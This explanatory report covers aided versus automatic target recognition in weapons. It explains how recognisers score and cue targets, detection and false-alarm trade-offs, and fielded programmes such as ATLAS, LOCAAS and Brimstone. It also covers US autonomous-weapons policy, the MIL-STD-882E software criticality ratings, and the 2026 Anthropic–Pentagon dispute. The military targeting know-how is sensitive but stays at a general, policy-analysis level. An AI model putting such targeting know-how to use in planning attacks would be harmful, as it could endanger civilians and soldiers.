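# Aided and automatic target recognition, and whether a human decision lowers the assurance burden

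## What is the difference between aided and automatic target recognition?

Target recognition software searches the output of a military sensor, such as a thermal camera or a radar, for things an armed force might want to attack, and classifies what it finds. Engineers have worked on it since the 1970s. In automatic target recognition (ATR), the software's output can direct a weapon without a person intervening. In aided target recognition (AiTR), the software marks possible targets on a screen, and an operator decides what they are and whether to fire. Each mark, whether a box, a label or an alert, is called a cue.

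Much of the interest in the distinction comes from the argument that the software's makers should have to prove less before soldiers use it if a person looks at every cue before anyone fires, since that person can catch the software's mistakes. Armed forces have acted on this argument, but it is not obviously right because it assumes that the operator does catch the mistakes.

The standard definitions come from people who built and tested these systems. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) described ATR as fully autonomous, as in the last phase of a missile's flight, when its seeker finds the target on its own. He described AiTR as software that annotates an image for a human observer, who makes the final decision about whether the annotations are correct and what to do about them. Schachter's textbook chapter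 *Definitions and Performance Measures* similarly defines ATR in the narrow sense as the unaided processing of sensor data to locate and classify targets, and uses "AiTR" to stress that a human is in the decision-making loop.

Few people use "ATR" only in the narrow sense. Schachter notes that the term is often used for the whole field of military image exploitation, and that most ATR systems are AiTR systems in the broader context. In *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (1997), Ratches, Walters and colleagues treated aided recognition as a subset of ATR. So a paper with "ATR" in its title may well describe software that only draws boxes for an analyst.

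### From an image to a label

Suppose a thermal camera on an armoured vehicle is pointed across a valley, and a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, stands at the edge of a wood on the far side. The software first removes noise, steadies the image and fills in dead pixels. Then a fast initial stage, the prescreener, searches for roughly vehicle-sized patches that stand out from their surroundings. This rules out almost all of the image and leaves a short list of candidate regions, which might include the tank, a patch of sun-warmed ground and an opening between two trees.

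A slower second stage, the classifier, examines each candidate. Ratches and colleagues describe how recognisers of the early 1980s traced the object's edges, joined them into a closed outline and measured features that a designer had picked by intuition, such as perimeter or the ratio of height to length. Together, these measurements placed the object at a point in a "feature space", and the software checked whether that point lay in the region that training examples had established as belonging to targets. Later systems compared the candidate's part of the image with stored pictures of each vehicle, adjusted for distance and viewing angle, and took the best match. Current ones mostly use neural networks, which learn their features from labelled images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the same shift for synthetic aperture radar (SAR),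 which builds a detailed image from radar echoes. The classical radar design has a middle stage that removes natural clutter before classification, but is otherwise much the same.

Finally, the system reports a position in the image and on the map, a label, and a score. In the aided role, the operator might see a box around the T-72 with "tank, 0.8" beside it.

Schachter treats a score of 0.8 for "tank" as an 80% chance that the object is a tank only under certain conditions. The scores for all possible labels must add up to one, the training images must resemble what the camera now sees, and the calculation usually assumes that every kind of vehicle is equally common. That last assumption can make the score very misleading. Suppose the software, using that assumption, gives 0.8 to "tank" and 0.2 to "truck". On a road where trucks outnumber tanks twenty to one, the same picture implies only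 about one chance in six of a tank. People often call the score a "confidence", but they are using the word colloquially, not in its statistical sense.

The operator may also have to check a cue using less image data than the software used to produce it. In Schachter's example, the recogniser receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, while the operator sees 30 frames a second at 8 bits per pixel, with boxes drawn on top.

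Labels also differ in how much they claim, and the field has a ladder of terms for this. For the T-72 at the edge of the wood:

- Detection means telling that there is an object there at all, as opposed to background or noise.
- Classification means telling that it is a tracked vehicle and not a wheeled one.
- Recognition means telling that it is a tank and not, say, an armoured personnel carrier.
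- Identification means telling that it is a T-72 and not an American M1.

"Target recognition" covers every level from detection to identification, including the one called recognition, and a stage called a "classifier" may work at any of them. Each level requires more detail than the one before. John Johnson found in the 1950s that a person needs to resolve one pair of light and dark lines across an object's smallest dimension to detect it, four pairs to recognise it and eight to identify it. So with the same camera and clear air, people can detect a tank at about eight times the distance at which they can identify it.

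Even the top level does not tell a soldier whether a vehicle is friendly or hostile. Several armies own T-72s, including some in NATO, and Schachter lists the enemy T-72 and the NATO T-72 as a case that fits awkwardly into any tree of vehicle types. Programmes also define the levels to suit their own needs. In one that dealt with people on foot, a person counted as "identified" once the software had established that they were carrying a large weapon and not timber or farm tools.

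### Detections, false alarms and the threshold

Two numbers describe how well the software detects targets. The probability of detection is the number of targets the software correctly marks, divided by the number present. If a test contains 100 target vehicles and the software marks 80 of them, the probability of detection is 0.8. A false alarm is a mark that corresponds to no target, and in the aided role it reaches the operator as a false cue. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms per image, per hour, per square kilometre of ground, or per square degree of the camera's view.

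Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. Software that marked every pixel, for example, would detect every target. Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the software reports an object. If the T-72 has pulled back behind a bush and now scores 0.6, while the warm patch of ground scores 0.55, the software misses the tank at a threshold of 0.7 and reports both the tank and the ground at 0.5. Plotting detections against false alarms at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so getting more detections and fewer false alarms at once requires a better recogniser.

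A detection rate can be misleading without the false alarm rate. Ratches and colleagues report US Army tests in which people and several recognisers worked on the same imagery, with fairly little clutter. On average, the machines detected 69% of the targets and the people 68%, but the machines produced about 8.2 false alarms per square degree and the people about 0.23, a factor of about 35. The algorithms were from the 1980s and 1990s, so these particular numbers are out of date.

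The share of cues that mark a real target probably matters more to an operator than either of these numbers. If the software finds 80 of the 100 vehicles but also marks 320 rocks, bushes and farm buildings, only one cue in five is right, even though the probability of detection is still 0.8. This share falls as real targets get rarer, even if the software doesn't change.

All of these figures depend on the test. Ratches points out that an ROC curve is unique to one processor, one scene, one training set and one test set, and calls this the bane of the technology. Schachter says that setting a threshold on a fielded system gives no assurance of a given performance on new data. The number of false alarms also depends on the scoring rule. In video, one rock can count as 30 false alarms a second or as one.

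### Who acts on the output

The processing chain does not depend on who receives its report. ATLAS, a US Army targeting system, counts as aided recognition. According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, its algorithm determines whether an object is a target, turns the weapon towards it, and sets up the firing solution and the right ammunition, leaving the soldier to decide whether to fire. An engineer could remove the soldier's decision without changing the recogniser.

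The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, is an even clearer case. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes it as able to carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can intervene, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final decision on each target. The same aircraft with the same software can therefore be used for either AiTR or ATR, depending on the procedure chosen.

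The role does affect what counts as good enough, however. Suppose two trucks stand side by side and the software marks the gap between them. This is an error if the mark is a weapon's aim point. But if the mark is only used to cut out a piece of the image for an operator to look at, both trucks appear in it and no harm follows. Schachter notes that testers may relax the penalty in such a case.

The phrase "a human in the loop" is used for more than one kind of human control. In one, the operator must approve each engagement. AiTR normally implies this arrangement, and it is how the chief executive of the Altius's maker described that weapon. In another, the operator has only a veto, so the weapon proceeds unless the person stops it. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or too slow, a weapon that needs approval will hold its fire, but one subject only to a veto will shoot.

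In the remaining arrangement, nobody intervenes after launch. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten drones descended on a field and killed at least two soldiers. People had selected the area and launched the drones, but software identified the targets. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls the three arrangements semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous. It classifies the second, in which a person can veto an attack, as a type of autonomous weapon.

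### What assurance means

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe and reliable enough for its intended use. It needs the argument as well as the evidence because test results can predict how a system will perform in battle only if there is reason to think the battlefield will resemble the test. The Department of Defense asks for testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The assurance burden is how much someone has to show, by testing or analysis, before a system may enter service.

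This burden can be very large for target recognition. To verify a requirement of no more than one false alarm per thousand square kilometres, Schachter writes, testers would need to identify every object across an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which he regards as infeasible. That test would cover only one set of conditions. A tank's thermal image changes with the time of day, the season, rain, whether the engine is running, and whether the tank is under a camouflage net, so a result from one set of conditions may not hold in another.

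Failures are harder to predict in learned recognisers. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out where it will fail, but a neural network's rule is spread over millions of numbers and may not depend on the target at all. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network that scored 99% on a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles. The same kind of network scored 73% when trained and tested on those images with the vehicles blacked out. On a newer set of civilian vehicles, accuracy fell from 97% in the scenes used for training to 23% in new ones.

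A tester who saw only the 99% figure would not know any of this. If such a network guides a missile seeker, its errors directly affect what the warhead hits. If it cues an operator on a screen, the same error only delays the operator by a few seconds, as long as the operator rejects the cue.

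## Why have armed forces put a person between the recogniser and the weapon?

Armed forces originally kept a person between the recogniser and the weapon because recognisers were not good enough to work alone. The US Army evaluated more than 75 of them between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. Ratches and colleagues report that the early systems detected no more than 70% of targets, even in low clutter (scenes with few objects that resemble a target). When these systems did find a vehicle, they classified its type little better than chance. In 1997 Ratches and colleagues still called acceptable autonomous operation "unattainable" for the military, and described aided recognition as the less ambitious goal that the Army was pursuing.

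By 2011 the software had improved, but Ratches still expected aided recognition to mature before full automation. Software does worst at the upper levels of the scale from detection to identification. In the aided role it can leave those levels to the operator and only has to show them where to look. People were still much better than algorithms at telling targets from other objects, but they could not search quickly enough. In medium or heavy clutter the algorithms raised too many false alarms to work without an operator, and Ratches thought full automation might never come.

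The aided role made the Army's operators faster. Ratches reports that operators with a recogniser's help found targets about ten times faster than operators without one, citing a 1996 Army conference paper and a 2005 comparison of human and machine detection. A speed-up of that size is plausible because most of the work is searching. A gunner has to sweep a narrow sight across a wide arc, and software that picks out five places to look removes most of the sweeping. But the figure measures only time, and an operator who approved every cue without looking at it would be even faster.

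### What a false cue costs

An operator who rejects a false cue loses a few seconds, while a missile acting on the same error may kill someone. This difference is the core of the engineering case for the aided role. If an operator checks the cues, engineers can set a low threshold that catches most targets and leave the operator to reject the false ones, whereas without that check they have to set a high threshold and accept that the weapon will miss more targets.

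*Report on Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005) gives the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's figures for radar recognisers tested on 12 types of target and 15 other vehicles. At a setting that found 90% of the targets, background clutter produced about one false alarm per square kilometre. The software also labelled as targets half of the non-target objects it examined, including 90% of the non-target vehicles of about the right size. At a stricter setting, clutter produced one false alarm per 50 square kilometres and the software labelled one non-target in ten as a target, but it found only half the targets.

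An operator might be able to use the first setting. An automatic weapon would need something closer to the second, and even then it would attack some of the civilian or friendly vehicles it encountered. The Board concluded that recognition software could aid the judgment of pilots and image analysts but not replace it, and that the software was not ready for fully autonomous weapons.

However, checking false detections can use up all the time that the software was supposed to save. The Board modelled a single aircraft that searches 4,000 square kilometres an hour and has to stop searching to confirm each detection. Its effective search rate is the original rate divided by (1 + original rate × false detections per square kilometre × hours per confirmation). With one false detection per square kilometre and a minute for each confirmation, the effective rate drops to about 59 square kilometres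 an hour. At the stricter setting it is about 1,700. Ratches notes that soldiers who get enough false detections will switch the system off, and that a crew who fire at a false target give away their position.

The Board also assumed in its model that the confirming step rejects every false detection and accepts every real one. The confirming sensor did not have to be a person, but the case for aided recognition rests on much the same assumption about the operator. The Board does not seem to have relied on this assumption in its advice on testing. It recommended that an independent body certify recognition systems, explicitly including "assisted" as well as automated ones, before the Air Force bought them.

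### Law, ethics and speed of fielding

Reliability is only one reason to keep a person between the recogniser and the weapon. If the recogniser never made a mistake, the reliability argument would no longer apply, but someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide who dies would still object.

The legal reason for keeping a person there depends only partly on how reliable the recogniser is. Pilots are responsible for following the rules of engagement, a force's orders about when it may fire, however good the software is. But Dougherty attributes the legal limits on autonomous weapons largely to technical weaknesses, namely too many false alarms and too few correct identifications. On that view, the limits would loosen if recognisers improved.

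Keeping a person in between also lets armed forces field the software sooner. An army that does not trust its software to fire can still use it to point out targets, and can do so years earlier. United States policy adds to this incentive by exempting most semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review that it requires for autonomous ones. From the outside, this motive can look the same as caution, since both lead to an operator at a screen. But a developer in a hurry may be satisfied with the operator's presence, without the evidence a cautious developer would want that the operator catches errors.

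### From Comanche to ATLAS

The Comanche was a stealthy two-seat scout and attack helicopter, and Ratches names its fire control as the main focus of American recognition work before the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Airforce Technology, its software tracked targets and threats and presented the analysed data to the crew. In *Comanche Helicopter* (1992), Congress's auditors at GAO counted the target detection system among the parts that still posed technical risks after a decade of work. Eleven years later, the Pentagon's test office reported in *Comanche (RAH-66)* that the detection software was "outstanding" in laboratory tests on known terrain, but that its performance could fall in complex clutter. The Army cancelled the helicopter in 2004, before the next round of development testing began, so there is no field evidence of how well its two pilots would have checked the software's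 cues.

LOCAAS, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, was a small American munition designed to fly over an area, use laser radar to find a vehicle and attack it without human help. In an early test that Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, an unpowered version with no warhead picked out a Scud missile launcher from an array of tank targets. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, said it would have scored a direct hit. The result was good, but the test used a prepared array in which every object was a military vehicle of a known type.

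The programme later became the Air Force's top priority in armament development, but Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that its future might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop" capability. Lockheed Martin then flew the munition with an operator connected. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it covered more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes while searching for targets, identifying them and reporting back. DefenceTalk adds that the operator, using a map on a laptop, redirected it in flight towards a moving vehicle that other sensors were tracking.

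The LOCAAS link was more than a safety measure. It let a person redirect an attack, and it also let the munition send target locations to other forces. The weapon was still cancelled, according to Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*.

Britain made a similar change to a missile already in service. The Royal Air Force's Brimstone, designed to attack columns of armoured vehicles, originally used a millimetre-wave radar to search for and select a target after launch. This suited a war in which anything shaped like a tank beyond the front line was probably hostile, but it was much less suitable in Afghanistan, where the targets were often ordinary trucks near civilians and the rules of engagement required aircrew to identify each one. A version fielded in 2008 added a laser mode, in which a person holds a laser spot on the chosen vehicle and the missile homes on the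 reflection. A more accurate radar recogniser would not have solved the problem, because a truck's radar echo does not show who is driving it. The motive was mainly legal, although the sensor's limits made the legal problem worse.

The argument over ATLAS, the US Army's gunnery aid for armoured vehicles, was about whether the Army intended to let machines decide to kill, not about how accurate the software had to be. In an early 2019 notice, the Army asked industry for technology that would let ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could manually. Press reports described this as a plan for tanks that kill on their own. The Army then amended the notice to say that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applied, that its policy had not changed, and that any use of AI in the programme had to meet its legal and ethical standards. It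 also pointed to the soldier who would decide whether to kill.

The soldier's part in ATLAS is fairly small. When the software detects a possible target, it sends the soldier a picture, and if the soldier selects it, the sensor turns to the object. In an Army report quoted by The National Interest, an Army psychologist said that soldiers testing a virtual prototype could easily lose track of where they had been searching before they followed a cue, so the developers worked on a way to return them to that spot.

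Accuracy claims for ATLAS need some care. General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, compared a recogniser that was correct up to 98% of the time with young soldiers who became gunners after identifying about 70% of vehicles on flashcards. But in The National Interest's *The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade* (2021), he said only that 98% was "not unimaginable" if the training data were right. The Army had meanwhile asked industry for better detection and false alarm rates, citing a shortage of relevant data and targets half hidden in tree lines. In the same article, Brigadier General Ross Coffman said that American forces shoot on "identify", while their enemies may shoot on "detect". A crew following that rule still has to identify the vehicle for itself, even if the software finds it quickly.

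### Drones that home on a marked target

Many recent attack drones divide the work differently. The operator finds a vehicle in the drone's video and marks it, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it until impact. The reason is largely practical, since jamming or terrain can cut the radio link. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force*, a drone that can lock on to its target can finish a dive that takes it too low for radio control.

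This is a much easier task for a recogniser than searching a landscape. At one false alarm per square kilometre, a weapon that searches 50 square kilometres on its own would produce about 50 false alarms on average, while one that searches only a patch 100 metres square around the operator's mark would produce about 0.01. In 2005 the Air Force's advisers judged terminal guidance, which steers a weapon in the last stage of its flight, to be well within the technology of the time, because a person had already chosen the target and narrowed the search.

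But whereas the ATLAS software proposes a target that the soldier can reject, an operator who marks a target for a drone decides first, and any mistake by the software comes afterwards. If the tracker slips from the marked truck to a similar one parked beside it, and the link is already down, nobody can correct it. The operator's decision therefore guards against choosing the wrong target, but not against the software losing the right one. Evidence about how well operators judge cues does not cover that second error, so the tracker itself has to be tested.

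### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, publicly fought over, among other things, whether software could be trusted to select targets alone. Claude is a general-purpose language model, not a target recogniser. The military used it for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that neither Claude nor any other leading AI model was publicly known to be part of an autonomous weapon.

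According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

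Anthropic's main stated reason for the weapons restriction was reliability. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. This is close to what the Air Force's advisers had said about radar recognisers two decades earlier. Amodei objected to mass surveillance because it was incompatible with democratic values and the law had not caught up with the technology, so more reliable models would not have resolved that objection. The company also told the court that abandoning its restrictions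 would contradict its deeply held values, so its position on weapons was not purely technical either.

Anthropic's case on weapons was about what its models could safely do. The Pentagon mainly disputed who should decide that, rather than arguing that Claude was reliable enough. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to the court's account of a February meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but objected to a supplier holding a veto over the military. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he had raised cases such as a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and Anthropic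 had offered an exception for each. Michael thought this unworkable because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years.

Michael did make one argument about risk, which uses the same asymmetry as the engineering case for aided recognition. With only 90 seconds to respond to a missile, he said, a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what they were shooting at, while an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against something already on its way to attack. He said much the same of a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. In these cases a false alarm does relatively little harm and a delay could kill many people, so a person in the loop may make things worse. The argument is reasonable for an interceptor in space. It is weaker for the laser if friendly or civilian aircraft fly nearby, and it does not apply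 to a munition searching a road for trucks.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. In an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a federal appeals court identified the refusal to allow the two uses as the impetus for that decision. In August the district court held that a designation under one statute was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September the appeals court upheld a separate designation under another statute (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and in October the company requested a rehearing (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Neither court had to decide whether Claude could reliably select targets.

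## Which rules ask less of a system when a person decides?

In the United States, a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected does not need review by three senior Pentagon officials, but it still has to be tested. The Pentagon's safety standard requires less analysis of software that only informs a person. Lawyers disagree about whether such software needs the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. None of these rules limits how often the operator may approve a false cue.

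### Directive 3000.09 and the senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced a 2012 text as the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Software in such a weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon in. The definition also allows "cuing potential targets to operators", so a weapon that uses aided target recognition is semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to select.

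An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A semi-autonomous weapon needs neither approval if its makers don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. It goes through the ordinary acquisition process, where officials are supposed to document why it is exempt.

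This saves a developer time and removes two occasions for a senior official to refuse approval. It may save less time than it did under the 2012 text. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision replaced a vague review process with a clear procedure, with a flowchart and a working group to advise programmes, and added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The exemption does not cover testing. The directive requires "rigorous" verification of hardware and software, and realistic testing, for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that the AI is robust. The armed services must also design interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and certify that the operators have been trained. American policy therefore requires serious testing of a recogniser even when a soldier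 makes the final decision.

But the directive doesn't specify how much testing is enough, because it doesn't quantify the "sufficient confidence" it requires. A programme manager who believes operators will catch most errors can reach that confidence in the software sooner than one who doubts it. The human decision can therefore lower the assurance burden in practice even where the written requirement is the same.

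The directive's definition of a failure does at least include failures that result from human error or from faulty interaction between person and machine. It is less clear whether a wrong approval counts as an "unintended engagement", the outcome that testing is supposed to make rare. The directive defines this as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An operator who approves a cue on a farm truck, believing it to be a missile launcher, intends to hit that object but does not intend to hit a farm truck. The wording leaves room to argue that this engagement was intended, but the sensible reading is that it was not, because otherwise the most serious error in aided recognition would fall outside the risk that testers have to reduce.

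### Where the exemption stops

The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of selecting each target individually. A type of tank does not count as a group. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, the definition leaves it uncertain whether they are still attacking what the operator selected.

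If the drones are still semi-autonomous, they need no senior review, even though their recognisers must now tell tanks from other vehicles over a wide area, as an automatic system would, and no person will see the result before the attack.

Weapons that can work either way raise a similar difficulty. The directive requires senior review for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but the exemption depends on whether anyone intends the weapon to function autonomously. A drone like the Altius might be able to do so even if its owners always require an operator's approval, and an armed force could reasonably call that drone semi-autonomous. Its commanders would then need senior approval before using or modifying it to select targets on its own, so the exemption would depend on people following a procedure as much as on the engineering.

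A few weapons are exempt from senior review even though no person decides on each target. The directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select objects and not people. Emil Michael's example of a laser protecting a base from drones would probably qualify if an operator could intervene. The exemption seems to be based on the narrow task and the danger of delay.

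The directive applies only to weapon systems, so some targeting software may fall outside it. A recogniser in a tank's gunsight is much easier to regard as part of a weapon than a program on a headquarters server that searches drone footage and gives an analyst a list of buildings to consider, although an air force may bomb those buildings a few hours later. If the program is not a weapon system, the directive's testing duties don't apply to it, and any testing it gets will depend on other rules. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

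### The 2026 review and the Senate's provisions

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI but also required rigorous testing and evaluation. It gave no instruction about the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, so an update could leave the exemption alone, widen it, or make it matter less by easing the review for autonomous weapons.

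Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or made it harder for operators to exercise judgment. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that less rigorous review could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He also asked what protections would apply when forces use targeting recommendations from AI decision aids, which the 2023 text may not cover.

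The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Meanwhile, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to reach initial operating capability by October 2027.

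The Senate Armed Services Committee instead sought to write much of the existing policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft of the annual defence bill that the committee finished on 10 June. Its provisions would give the directive's review process a statutory basis and specify criteria for testing. The systems they cover would have to let people supervise them and stop an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

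If those provisions became law, a defence secretary could no longer drop the review process by rewriting a directive. The provisions would probably preserve the advantage for semi-autonomous weapons, since they codify the existing process. The incident reports might be more useful for aided recognition. If they included cases where an operator approved a false cue, or nearly did, they would provide evidence that test ranges rarely produce. However, the draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The provisions were also still a committee draft, and would have no legal force unless both chambers passed a bill containing them.

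### How the safety standard rates software

The directive requires the armed services to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. The standard is much more explicit about how a human decision reduces the required work, because engineers look up that work in a table.

For most hazards, engineers using the standard combine how bad an accident could be with how likely it is. For software, they replace likelihood with how much control the software has, because it is hard to estimate how likely a particular software function is to fail. They put each function in one of five control categories and combine the category with the severity of the worst accident to get a "software criticality index" from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

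An accident counts as catastrophic if it could kill someone unintentionally. The categories then work out as follows:

| Control category | What the software does | Index if an error could be catastrophic | Required safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for a safe intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
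| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time to intervene, or displays information that demands immediate action | 1 | The same as for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, where avoiding an accident requires no action from the operator | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
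| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls anything hazardous nor supplies safety information | 5 | None specific to safety |

The safety standard and the directive define "semi-autonomous" differently. A weapon that fires unless an operator vetoes it is autonomous under the directive, but its software could belong in category 2, the standard's semi-autonomous category.

A recogniser on an armoured vehicle might mistake a friendly troop carrier for an enemy one. If the vehicle's gun fired on the carrier, people could die, so the severity is catastrophic. If the recogniser directs the gun by itself and nobody can step in, it belongs in category 1 and gets an index of 1. Engineers then have to analyse its requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and follow this with in-depth safety testing.

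If the same recogniser only draws a box on the gunner's screen and engineers put it in category 4, its index becomes 3. They still have to analyse the requirements, such as what the software should do when it detects a friendly vehicle, and the architecture, such as whether a fault in the recogniser could reach the firing circuit. They also still have to do in-depth safety testing. They no longer have to analyse the detailed design or the code, even though the software and the worst possible accident are the same.

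Moving from index 1 to index 3 also changes who can accept the risk of unfinished work. If a programme skips the required tasks, the standard classifies the gap as a high risk at index 1 and a medium risk at index 3. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a high risk needs acceptance by the armed service's top acquisition official, while the programme's manager can accept a medium one.

### Does a cue belong in category 4?

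Category 4 covers information that an operator uses to make decisions but that "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap". A false cue seems to fit, because a gunner can avoid a mishap by ignoring a box around a friendly vehicle.

There is also a good case for category 3, which includes safety-critical information "used to make critical decisions", because whether to fire at a vehicle with people inside is a critical decision. Systems like ATLAS, which turns the weapon towards the target and prepares the shot, fit category 3 even better, because the soldier completes a command that the software has begun. At category 3 the index for a catastrophic error is 2, and only the code analysis is no longer required.

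But category 3 also requires several independent safeguards against each hazard. A gunner who looks at the same thermal image as the recogniser is a safeguard, though not a very independent one, since fog or a camouflage net can mislead both. A second sensor, or a radio system that identifies friendly vehicles, would be more independent. If the safeguards were missing, a strict assessor might rate the recogniser as category 2 instead. Its index would then be 1, and the gunner's decision would not reduce the assurance required.

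So the rating depends heavily on a judgment about the operator, but the table has no column for the operator's performance. The control category can be the same whether a gunner rejects 99% of false cues or 10%. Engineers would need to run experiments to find out whether operators catch errors, and the table doesn't require any.

A defender of the standard could reply that the table only sets the rigour of the software work. Engineers still have to assess the risk of an accident for the whole system, which the standard defines to include people. If gunners often approve false cues, the estimated likelihood of hitting a friendly vehicle should rise, whatever the software's index. This is a fair reply, but it only helps if somebody has measured how often gunners approve false cues. A programme that assumes an attentive gunner both when it sets the software's rigour and when it estimates the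 risk of an accident will count the same untested safeguard twice.

The analyses dropped at index 3 may also be worth less for a neural network than for older software. Reading the code of a hand-written recogniser could reveal a bad rule, but a neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply numbers, and its errors come from what it learned. Shaya's radar networks could well have passed a code review. Testing on new scenes would have been more likely to expose their reliance on the background, and the standard requires in-depth testing at both index 1 and index 3. Losing the design analysis could matter more if engineers would have used it to examine the training data.

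### Is a decision aid a weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it runs its own legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 requires them for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

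A human decision doesn't exempt a weapon from this review, but it can matter to the earlier question of whether a system is a weapon, means or method of warfare. A recogniser built into a missile or a gunsight is fairly clearly part of a weapon. The dispute is about separate software that recommends targets to a person, who then orders an attack with another weapon.

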